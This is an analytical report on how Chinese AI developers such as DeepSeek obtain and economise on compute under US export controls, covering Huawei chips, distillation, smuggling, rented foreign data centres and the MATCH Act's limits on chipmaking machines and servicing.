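### What DeepSeek trained and ran V4 on

DeepSeek has not said which chips it used to train V4. Hours after the preview came out, Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported. Huawei made no such claim about V4-Pro. An unnamed senior American official had earlier said that DeepSeek trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, in breach of the export controls, but the source of that information is unknown.

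The technical report mentions Ascend when it describes a program that lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. DeepSeek tested the program on Nvidia and Huawei chips and found that it sped up inference by 50 to 73 percent in general use. The company published only the Nvidia version. This shows that DeepSeek's engineers did serious work on Ascend, but not that they trained the model on it.

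Partial training on Huawei chips would fit what others in the industry describe. Practitioners at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July told Graylin that leading Chinese developers still trained mostly on Blackwell-class chips, accessed through partners abroad. One practitioner called Huawei's chips "less than H100".

The evidence for inference is much stronger. Huawei adapted its whole line of large Ascend systems to run DeepSeek's V4, according to the South China Morning Post. But Huawei's newest chips were in short supply in April. DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash and blamed a shortage of high-end compute. It said the price could fall sharply once Huawei's 950 systems shipped in quantity later in the year.

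### Is the gap widening?

The Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that Huawei was falling further behind. It estimated that Nvidia's best chip was five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. Feith told senators that the current gap was five to eight times and cited the Council's forecast of 17. Epoch AI gives similar figures of nearly seven times in 2026 and 17.5 times in 2027.

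Bernstein, an investment research firm, disagrees, putting the gap at about four times and expecting little change through 2030, according to *Huawei's AI Chips Unveiled Again* (추, 2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report. Much of the disagreement about the present gap could come from the numerical precision used in the comparison. A B300 is 4.5 times as fast as an Ascend 950 at FP16 or FP8, but 6.75 times as fast at FP4, where Nvidia has made its largest recent gains. The higher ratio overstates the gap for work that cannot use FP4.

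The forecast of a 17-fold gap in 2027 also looks too high now. Huawei had planned to release the Ascend 960, which should be twice as fast as the 950, at the end of that year. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company moved the training version forward by three quarters. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's Rubin is about nine times as fast as the 960 at FP4. If Huawei keeps to the new date, the gap for most of 2027 would be closer to nine than to 17. That is still wider than today's gap, so the Council's claim that the gap will widen holds.

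Despite the early release, Peddie notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not keep up with demand. Chinese technology firms had ordered hundreds of thousands of the new chips by April, and the rush raised Huawei's prices by about 20 percent, according to TrendForce (2026). These orders are good evidence that customers find the chips useful. The higher prices and unfilled orders support Feith's view that the controls on chipmaking machines and memory are limiting Huawei's growth.

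The gap in total output is also growing. Even in its high case, the Council expected Huawei to produce 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and only 2 percent as much in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei matched the high case for 2025, and Huawei's output is still below 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026. Bernstein's estimate that China had 14 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025 is consistent with this, because it covers all the chips in use in China, including American ones.

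But a falling share of a fast-growing total can still be a large amount of computing. The 10,000 chips that could pre-train a model like V4-Pro in six weeks are about 1 percent of what Huawei made in 2025. Feith's comparison matters most if military and economic strength depends on having the largest training runs and the most AI agents. It matters less if a country needs only enough compute to reach a particular level of ability, since Huawei's output is rising and reaching that level takes less compute as methods improve.

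Epoch AI expects the main limit on Huawei to shift from memory supply to SMIC's older manufacturing process by about 2028. By then, growth in Chinese HBM production should have cut Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73 times to 11 times. Huawei could make many more chips, but the older process would keep each one slow. To compensate, Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits in an Ascend chip for the first time in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

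## How Chinese developers keep up with less computing power

American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies did in 2025, according to a Rhodium Group estimate in BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a Bank of Finland review. Yet the best Chinese models are only about six to nine months behind the best American ones, partly because a large difference in compute produces a much smaller difference in ability. Chinese developers have also found substitutes for compute, and they use more American chips than legal sales to China would suggest.

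Chan says Chinese developers keep up through efficient methods, distillation, smuggled chips and overseas data centres, but does not estimate how much each contributes. Their relative contributions matter for policy because chip controls can restrict some of them but hardly affect others.

### What a tenfold gap in compute is worth

A developer with less compute can reach the leader's present level later, once it can afford a training run as large as the leader's was. If both use the same methods, the delay is:

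lag in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *R* is how many times more compute the leader puts into its largest training run than the follower does, and *g* is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. The compute used to train leading models grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap would put the follower 19 months behind.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability about every eight months. Together with the growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow about 12-fold a year, so a tenfold gap in compute equals a lag of 11 months and a fourfold gap about seven.

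The gap in the largest training runs could well be smaller than the gap in investment, since a company with few chips can devote a larger share of them to one run. So a lag of six to nine months needs no single dramatic explanation. Under the formula, the lag stays the same as long as the ratio between the largest American and Chinese runs does, but it would double if the American advantage grew from fourfold to sixteenfold.

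### More efficient methods

DeepSeek's V4 saves compute mainly on long texts. A language model produces each new token by comparing it with the tokens before it, a step called attention. The model keeps a record of those earlier tokens, the KV cache, in the chip's memory. After a million tokens the cache is very large, and an ordinary model must read all of it for every new token.

V4's "compressed sparse attention" merges the records of neighbouring tokens, then uses only the merged records that seem relevant. If it merges tokens in groups of four and selects 1,000 groups, a million records become 250,000, and the main comparison covers only 1,000 of those. Other layers merge much larger groups and use them all, which preserves a rough view of the whole text. The model also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed.

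*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per new token and 10 percent of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10 percent of the operations and 7 percent of the cache. A chip with 100 GB free can hold ten long conversations at once if each needs a 10 GB cache, or 100 if each needs 1 GB. A smaller cache is especially useful on Huawei's 950PR, which is short of memory bandwidth. In September DeepSeek released another model built around a smaller cache, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports lower running costs again.

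These savings are much smaller for short questions, which leave little cache to compress. They also do little to reduce the compute needed for pre-training. V4-Pro's pre-training took roughly three times as many operations as V3's had 16 months earlier, while the training compute of leading models typically grows nearly sevenfold over that time. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro's reasoning about three to six months behind the best models.

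Most leading Chinese models, like V4, are also built from many "expert" networks. V4-Pro uses only 3 percent of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Chan adds that Alibaba and Moonshot, like DeepSeek, store some models as 4-bit numbers to save memory.

American companies also use these methods and can adopt whatever DeepSeek publishes. A method that halves everyone's costs leaves *R* unchanged, so it narrows the gap only while American companies lack it. The leading American laboratories publish much less about their methods, and outsiders can't tell which country is ahead in efficiency. Chip controls cannot deprive laboratories of methods they already know, and Chan thinks Chinese laboratories made efficiency central to their research largely because they were short of compute.

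### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computing power that someone else has already used. Engineers put hard questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep the good answers and train a "student" model to produce similar ones. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on using US models' outputs to train Chinese models, a form of distillation. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve an Alibaba model. Developers can also distil their own models. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models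 in fields such as mathematics and coding, then used distillation to combine their skills in V4.

On 8 September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of industrial-scale distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development.

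The number of tokens alone does not support such a strong claim. Ten billion tokens would be 0.03 percent of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. However, developers use distilled answers mostly in post-training, where a few good examples can greatly improve reasoning or coding. Distillation could therefore have had a large effect on particular skills, but most of what the model learned from raw text must have come from other sources.

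Some of the dates in the advisory are also wrong or badly explained. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after the period they give.

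The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, so even if the allegation is correct, the data probably affected only the last stages of training.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common and neutral technique. It said some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models, and it promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But in private talks in July, Chinese officials had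 told American officials that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne.

An American official familiar with those talks said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the smaller gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Chan also thinks distillation cannot fully explain the progress, since American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. The test results don't resolve the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on tasks it could not have seen in advance, as one would expect from a model that had copied a limited range of skills, but training on well-known public tests would produce the same pattern.

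Developers who use distillation depend on those ahead of them, because a student model needs a better teacher to keep improving this way. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on the day of the advisory, saying of the Chinese that "they can never get ahead of us", but this would be true only of developers who relied on distillation alone.

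Chip controls have little direct effect on distillation, since asking a model questions takes few chips. American AI companies can do more by watching for suspicious accounts and sharing what they find, as the agencies recommended. They can also hold back their strongest models, but they would lose sales.

### Chips bought before the controls

Chinese companies still use American chips they bought legally. DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to its technical report. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023. Chinese media reported that the investment fund behind DeepSeek had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls.

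Later purchases were much larger. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s to China in the quarter that included the April 2025 cutoff. Assuming a price of $12,000 each, that would be about 380,000 chips, with as much memory bandwidth as 450,000 H100s. The H20s can run models for customers for years.

A chip stockpile loses its value for training leading models much faster. A developer that had enough chips to match the leader today and bought no more would have about a quarter of the compute it needed after one year and an eighteenth after two, unless its methods improved faster than the leader's.

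Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls. A strong Chinese model in 2024 or early 2025 is weak evidence that the controls had failed, because developers could still train on chips bought before the rules took effect. The delay is longer if a similar chip stays on sale, because buyers can stockpile that one too. After the 2022 rule stopped sales of the H100, Chinese buyers had another year to stock up on the H800.

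### Chips diverted through third countries

The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would have about a sixth of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. If the number was only 10,000, smuggling would matter to a few laboratories but make little difference to the country as a whole.

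Criminal cases cover only a small part of the estimated trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced an investigation into a network that it accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. The $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, less than 4 percent of the central estimate for 2024.

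The allegations about Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, involve far more money. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips were suspected of going to China. Megaspeed told the New York Times in October 2025 that it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

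In late November 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. The US does not allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, so their presence suggests that someone broke the rules. The founder's link to the site does not prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips. The $12 billion does not measure smuggling either, because Megaspeed rents chips to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, where the chips are supposed to stay.

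Successful smuggling is evidence of poor enforcement, but it doesn't show that a ban would fail if officials enforced it well. Supporters of stricter controls can cite it when they ask for more inspectors or for the chip-tracking measures before Congress. The likely benefit of better enforcement depends on how much smuggling there is, which is hard to judge when estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

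### Rented chips in foreign data centres

Chinese developers can also train models on Nvidia chips outside China. They rent the chips in data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia, for example, and send data and instructions over the internet. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that leading Chinese developers still train mostly this way. If so, the best Chinese models depend more on rented Nvidia chips than on Huawei's chips.

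Individual leasing deals can provide enough computing power to pre-train a large model. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, the British company Nscale's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Tencent. Tencent is to get access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. At 34 percent of their theoretical FP16 speed, the share that engineers achieved on Huawei's 910C, those chips could pre-train a model like V4-Pro in about 24 days. The same job would take 10,000 of the Huawei chips about 41 days.

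For years it was unclear whether US export controls covered renting chips remotely. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to cover remote access, argued that the existing controls applied only to physical exports. He said this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

Some foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may also have bought their own Blackwell chips without licences after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, according to Quartz (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that its licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms had applied since 2023. But its guidance at the end of May (2026) also allowed legitimate data centres to keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

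On 12 November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington imposed the tighter rules they expected. Four days later, the US government announced the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November.

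Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of compute to a company with its headquarters or parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will consider applications case by case. Chips for recommending products or social media posts are exempt. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the seller reports the sale and the customer is an American company or belongs to one.

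The limit is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 220 of the newer B300s. Tencent's reported 6,000 chips would be about 27 times the limit. The limit allows small projects and ordinary business use but rules out unlicensed training runs as large as the one that produced V4-Pro.

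Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of new Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

Rental exposed a gap in the controls more than a failure to enforce a clear ban. The licence rule is too recent to have affected the models released in 2026, but it offers a test for 2027. If Chinese models fall further behind after the licence deadline, rented chips were probably important, provided that officials don't approve most applications. Rental also has an advantage over smuggling for the United States, because a provider can cut off a customer's access, while nobody can recall a chip that has been smuggled into China.

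### Talent

Good engineers make all these methods more productive, and China trains many of its own. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never left China to study or work, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek's success therefore did not depend mainly on people trained in the United States.

Chan makes a similar point about the whole field, noting that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in 2022. Chip controls do not limit how many researchers China educates, but they may affect what those researchers work on. Practitioners told Graylin that adapting models to Chinese chips took engineers a lot of time. American policy could do more about talent through visas and research jobs, which influence where Chinese researchers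 choose to work.

### Where a shortage shows first

A company short of compute can train a smaller model, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. It has good reason to protect its main training run, because its reputation depends on the result. The quality of the best models is therefore one of the last things a shortage would affect.

Serving customers takes a lot of computing power. BOFIT, citing China's National Data Administration, reports that Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from about 100 billion at the start of 2024. Processing a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it. Even if every token went through a model as small as V4-Flash, three days of that demand would take more arithmetic than pre-training V4-Pro. The actual amount of arithmetic may be lower because developers can store and reuse results for repeated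 text.

High prices and limits on use are early signs of a shortage of computing power. In April, for example, DeepSeek blamed the high price of V4-Pro on a lack of high-end compute. Such limits are costly for Chinese laboratories because, as Graylin and colleagues report, they earn little from text services at home and depend increasingly on customers abroad.

A shortage of experiments is harder to see from outside. Researchers test many ideas on a small scale before choosing a design for a large training run, and Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A laboratory that can test only a tenth as many ideas must choose them more carefully or borrow from others. It may still release a strong model this year but discover fewer of the methods it needs for the next one.

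Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's compute, while American companies could devote much of theirs to next-generation research. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

By July 2026, the people Graylin met in Shanghai thought they had learned to manage scarcity, although they still wanted better chips. Several said that laboratories with too little compute were more likely to cut back on safety testing. Developers have a reason to say this, since they want Washington to relax the controls, but their complaints of a shortage are consistent with the prices and the rush to rent compute abroad.

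A shortage of computing power should affect the largest training runs last. Kimi K3 was almost twice the size of V4, so Chinese developers could still build bigger models in the summer of 2026. It would be a clearer sign of trouble if their largest models stopped growing for a year while American ones kept growing.

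## What the MATCH Act would prohibit

The MATCH Act would stop almost every buyer in China from getting certain chipmaking machines, above all DUV immersion lithography machines. It would also cut off Chinese plants that make advanced chips from nearly all equipment and parts that depend on American technology. The bill is narrower than the ban on all chipmaking tools that some headlines suggest. Within three weeks of introducing it, the House sponsors softened it by replacing a ban on servicing machines in the advanced-chip plants with a licence requirement and no longer naming cryogenic etching tools.

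### Why the bill targets machines

Chinese developers can rent Nvidia chips abroad or keep using old ones, but China needs chipmaking machines to produce its own chips. The Center for a New American Security's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) argues that limits on machines therefore last longer than limits on chips. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a lithography machine determines a plant's output for much longer.

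Chinese plants cannot buy EUV machines, so they print their best chips with DUV immersion machines. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

smallest half-pitch = *k* × *λ* / *NA*

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a range of angles the lens gathers light from, and *k* depends on how well the plant controls the process. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has an *NA* of 1.35. With a *k* of 0.28, near the practical limit, the half-pitch is 40 nanometres and the lines are 80 nanometres apart. The finest lines in a 7-nanometre process are about 40 nanometres apart. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print these lines in one exposure.

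Plants without EUV use multi-patterning. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, print every second line and etch those lines into the layer below. Then they coat the wafer again and print the lines in between. Another version deposits thin walls along both sides of each printed line, removes the line and uses the walls as the pattern. Both versions add etching or deposition steps, and Chinese tools are much better at those steps than at lithography.

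The extra steps take time and ruin some chips. Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers, and each takes three exposures instead of one. The plant needs three times as much lithography time for those layers, or three times as many machines to keep the same output. If each exposure spoils 1 percent of the chips, ten exposures leave 90 percent usable and 30 leave 74 percent.

The exposures also have to line up, an alignment engineers call overlay. If the gaps between lines should be 20 nanometres and the second set of lines lands 3 nanometres to one side, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23. More precise machines waste fewer chips, but a plant can still make advanced chips on less precise machines if it accepts more waste.

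TrendForce notes that the Netherlands currently requires licences only for the more advanced immersion machines. Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used multi-patterning to make advanced chips on them, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a summary by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

### Machines barred throughout China

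The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), H.R. 8170, sets a general test for what it would bar. A machine or component meets this test if it depends on American technology and no "country of concern" makes a comparable one in high volume. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and, in the bill's first version, Cuba. The State Department could add other countries under an American arms embargo.

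The April text also named four kinds of equipment:

- DUV immersion machines, however precise or imprecise
- cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes into very cold wafers, mainly for flash memory
- cobalt deposition tools, which lay down a metal used in fine wiring
- tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked chips in HBM

The list also included everything that already needed a licence for any destination in China. The act would also bar items in three categories on the American control list, except those that officials found did not meet the general test.

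The Senate version, S. 4281, makes the test more exact. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a tool is exempt from the ban only if the countries of concern can make enough of it to meet 75 percent of their own demand. It must also be good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision.

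That is a high standard. If a Chinese machine were good enough for SMIC but slower than ASML's, ASML's would still be barred. Both April bills also compare the tools as of the day the bill becomes law, so later Chinese progress would not automatically lift a ban.

Many tools would remain on sale under this test. A Chinese company that makes simple chips for household appliances could buy unlisted foreign tools, including types that Chinese firms already make well, if it had no link to a covered company. Both bills also exempt existing plants in China that remain foreign-owned, such as the memory plants of the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Those plants could keep buying even the listed machines.

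The ban would go well beyond AI. Chinese plants also use immersion machines to make older chips, and Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office says the countrywide ban covers tools for "advanced and legacy chips". A maker of car chips could therefore lose access to a machine because another company could use the same model to make AI chips.

### Supplies to particular plants

The second ban applies to plants rather than machines, and it covers far more goods. The April bills name Huawei and the contract manufacturer Hua Hong, and they cover SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC by reference to a 2022 defence law. Every plant these companies own counts as a "covered facility", even if it makes only old designs. So does any other Chinese-owned plant that makes "advanced-node" chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* gives the existing American thresholds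 for that term as processors below 14 to 16 nanometres, working memory below 18 nanometres, and flash memory with at least 128 layers.

Suppliers could not send these plants any "applicable item". The term includes foreign goods with any controlled American content, goods made directly with American technology, and goods containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American tools. Most electronic equipment contains such a chip, so the definition, read literally, covers ordinary pumps with electronic controllers as well as lithography machines.

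The original House text also tried to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions by restructuring. It covered any plant that one of the named companies "ever has" owned or controlled, along with joint ventures and research partners. Under BIS's present Entity List, officials must judge each subsidiary separately, so a new company can trade until they list it, according to Tom's Hardware. Honor regained access to American technology this way after Huawei sold it, a route the House wording would have closed for chip plants.

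The bill would also bar foreign companies from selling lenses, lasers, valves or other parts with American technology to Chinese toolmakers such as Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which is trying to build a Chinese immersion lithography machine. This would make it harder for Chinese toolmakers to replace the foreign machines that the bill would deny to Chinese chipmakers.

### Parts and servicing

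A sales ban alone would work slowly, because the machines already in China could run for years if their makers kept maintaining them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants to calibrate machines and replace parts. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service tools at China's advanced plants, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still allow their own companies to do so.

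The bills define servicing broadly, to include repairs, installation, training, software updates, remote troubleshooting and maintenance advice. For example, an engineer in the Netherlands who helped a Chinese technician fix a machine by telephone would be servicing it.

ChinaTalk considers this the part of the bill that could matter most, but predictions of its effect vary widely. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the affected tools would stop working within a year. FDD Action says the bill could make Huawei's machines obsolete "within a few years". ChinaTalk itself thinks Chinese plants would not suddenly stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire local engineers in China, and if the companies left, the plants could hire those engineers directly at higher pay. Some specialised work would be harder to replace, because ASML sends engineers from abroad to do it.

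The number of working machines China would have left depends heavily on how often they fail. Suppose China has 300 immersion machines and cannot buy more. After five years, it would have 177 left if 10 percent stopped working each year, but only nine if half did. Plants could slow the decline by repairing some machines with parts from others, but they would then have fewer machines running.

Parts are probably a bigger obstacle than labour. A DUV machine gets its light from an excimer laser, a gas laser that wears out and needs replacing. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply these lasers. ChinaTalk thinks the bill is too vague to tell whether they could still deliver them, but the definitions seem to bar suppliers from sending a covered plant any laser that contains American technology. Enforcement is less certain, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to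 do as little as the law requires. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, could also provide a substitute, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copied parts.

### How the text changed between April and December

Baumgartner offered a rewritten bill dated 20 April, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it with further amendments on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The table compares the 20 April text with the two original versions.

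| Provision | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion machines | Named | Named | Covered by control number |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Named | Named | Not named |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Named | Not named |
| Licences to sell barred tools | Refused | Refused | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered plants | Licence required and refused | Licence required and refused | Licence required |
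| First list of tools and plants | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies to match the controls | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The substitute's change to the DUV provision is mostly a matter of wording. The substitute refers to an entry for lithography machines on the US control list but omits one of the entry's technical limits, apparently the one for overlay, so less precise immersion machines would still be covered. It uses the list as it stood on 1 January 2026, so officials could not exempt the machines by editing the list later.

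Dropping cryogenic etching tools from the list has a limited effect. Tom's Hardware reports that BIS already restricts these tools when they are going to advanced plants, so the change mainly preserves sales to plants making less advanced chips. Officials could also bar the tools from the whole country again if their yearly review found that no Chinese company made a comparable tool in volume.

Tom's Hardware reported that a draft of 16 April still named all five companies, but the substitute text of 20 April names neither Huawei nor Hua Hong. The substitute would still cover their advanced plants, because it applies to any plant in China that makes advanced chips, except existing foreign-owned plants. Their plants for older chips could fall outside the ban on supplies. The substitute also drops the wording about past owners and joint ventures, which makes it easier for a company to avoid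 the restrictions by selling or reorganising a plant.

The new rule on servicing could make the largest difference. The April bills would have required officials to refuse applications. The substitute requires a licence but doesn't clearly say how officials should decide. One clause requires them to certify each year that they and their allied counterparts review servicing applications "under the same standard". The phrase could refer to the presumption of denial in the previous clause, or it could mean only that every country must apply the same rule. An administration that wanted to keep Chinese plants running could choose the looser reading.

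The substitute would restrict parts more tightly than labour. Exports of goods to the covered plants would still face a ban or a presumption of denial, so an ASML engineer might get permission to repair a machine but be unable to bring the part it needs.

The deadlines also leave time for stockpiling. The April bills allowed up to 240 days (150 plus one 90-day extension), and the substitute allows up to 300. To grant the extension, officials must certify that allied governments are taking concrete steps and that the delay serves national security despite the risk of stockpiling. A machine bought during those 300 days could make chips for many years if the plant could maintain it, so weaker limits on servicing would make a stockpile more valuable.

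In June Baumgartner offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the substitute's deadlines, the presumption of denial and the servicing licence. It directs officials to consult allies when choosing which tools to control. It also drops the requirement that the secretaries of state, defence and energy agree to an extension, and lets officials keep some certifications and reports to Congress confidential. Outsiders might be unable to check whether an ally had matched the American controls as a result.

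The final wording was still unpublished on 4 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the defence bill could appear as soon as that week. If negotiators kept the June terms, the law would require a licence for servicing rather than ban it.

The House versions of the bill would bind future presidents less than some accounts suggest, because they expire after five years and leave officials to decide which further tools and plants to cover. Their presumption of denial also lets officials approve exceptions. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, says that relaxing the controls would take an act of Congress, and ChinaTalk describes them as nearly permanent. The Senate bill comes much closer to a permanent ban because it has no expiry date and requires refusal.

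### Controlling plants or the whole country

Many current US export rules for chipmaking machines depend on which plant will use them. A supplier may sell a machine to a plant that makes older chips but not to one that makes advanced chips. These rules allow ordinary trade, but officials must know what each plant makes and where each machine ends up.

Suppose a company has one plant making car chips and another making AI chips. It buys an immersion machine for the first plant and later moves it to the second, or converts the first to AI chips. The sale was legal, and the seller may not have known about the plan. To stop the company, American officials would have to discover and prove the change in a country that has no reason to help them.

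Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, similarly complains that existing controls are "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing avoids by using front companies (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026). The complaint has some basis, since BIS has accused firms of passing controlled machines to SMIC.

A countrywide ban would remove the need to track new machines within China, but it would not remove the machines already there. The bill would require a licence to transfer listed machines within the country, but a Chinese company could ignore an American rule about moving its own property. The restrictions on servicing would give Washington some leverage over such moves, because an immersion machine needs installation and calibration after it is moved, and the bill counts both as servicing. A manufacturer asked to do this work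 would also learn where the machine had gone.

The bill's prohibitions would burden customers who only want to make ordinary chips and the companies that sell to them. The bill would also keep plant-by-plant controls for existing foreign-owned factories in China, so officials would still have to make sure that machines sent to those factories stayed there.

### How much China depends on foreign machines

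Chinese chipmakers still buy a lot of foreign equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together had $19 billion of revenue from China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and ASML earned about 30 percent of its revenue there. The US directly exported only $4.2 billion of such equipment to China in 2024, so much of the American companies' revenue probably came from servicing and from machines they built in other countries.

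Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose endorsement Ricketts's office published, says China has used loopholes to buy "hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools". He doesn't say what period that total covers. It must span several years, and it probably includes many purchases that nobody considered a breach of the rules. He also notes that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one.

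The number of ASML machines in China is less certain. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), a briefing in favour of the bill, says that China has imported hundreds of DUV immersion machines from the Netherlands. A more exact count would help in judging the bill, because the machines already installed would limit what China could make after a sales ban.

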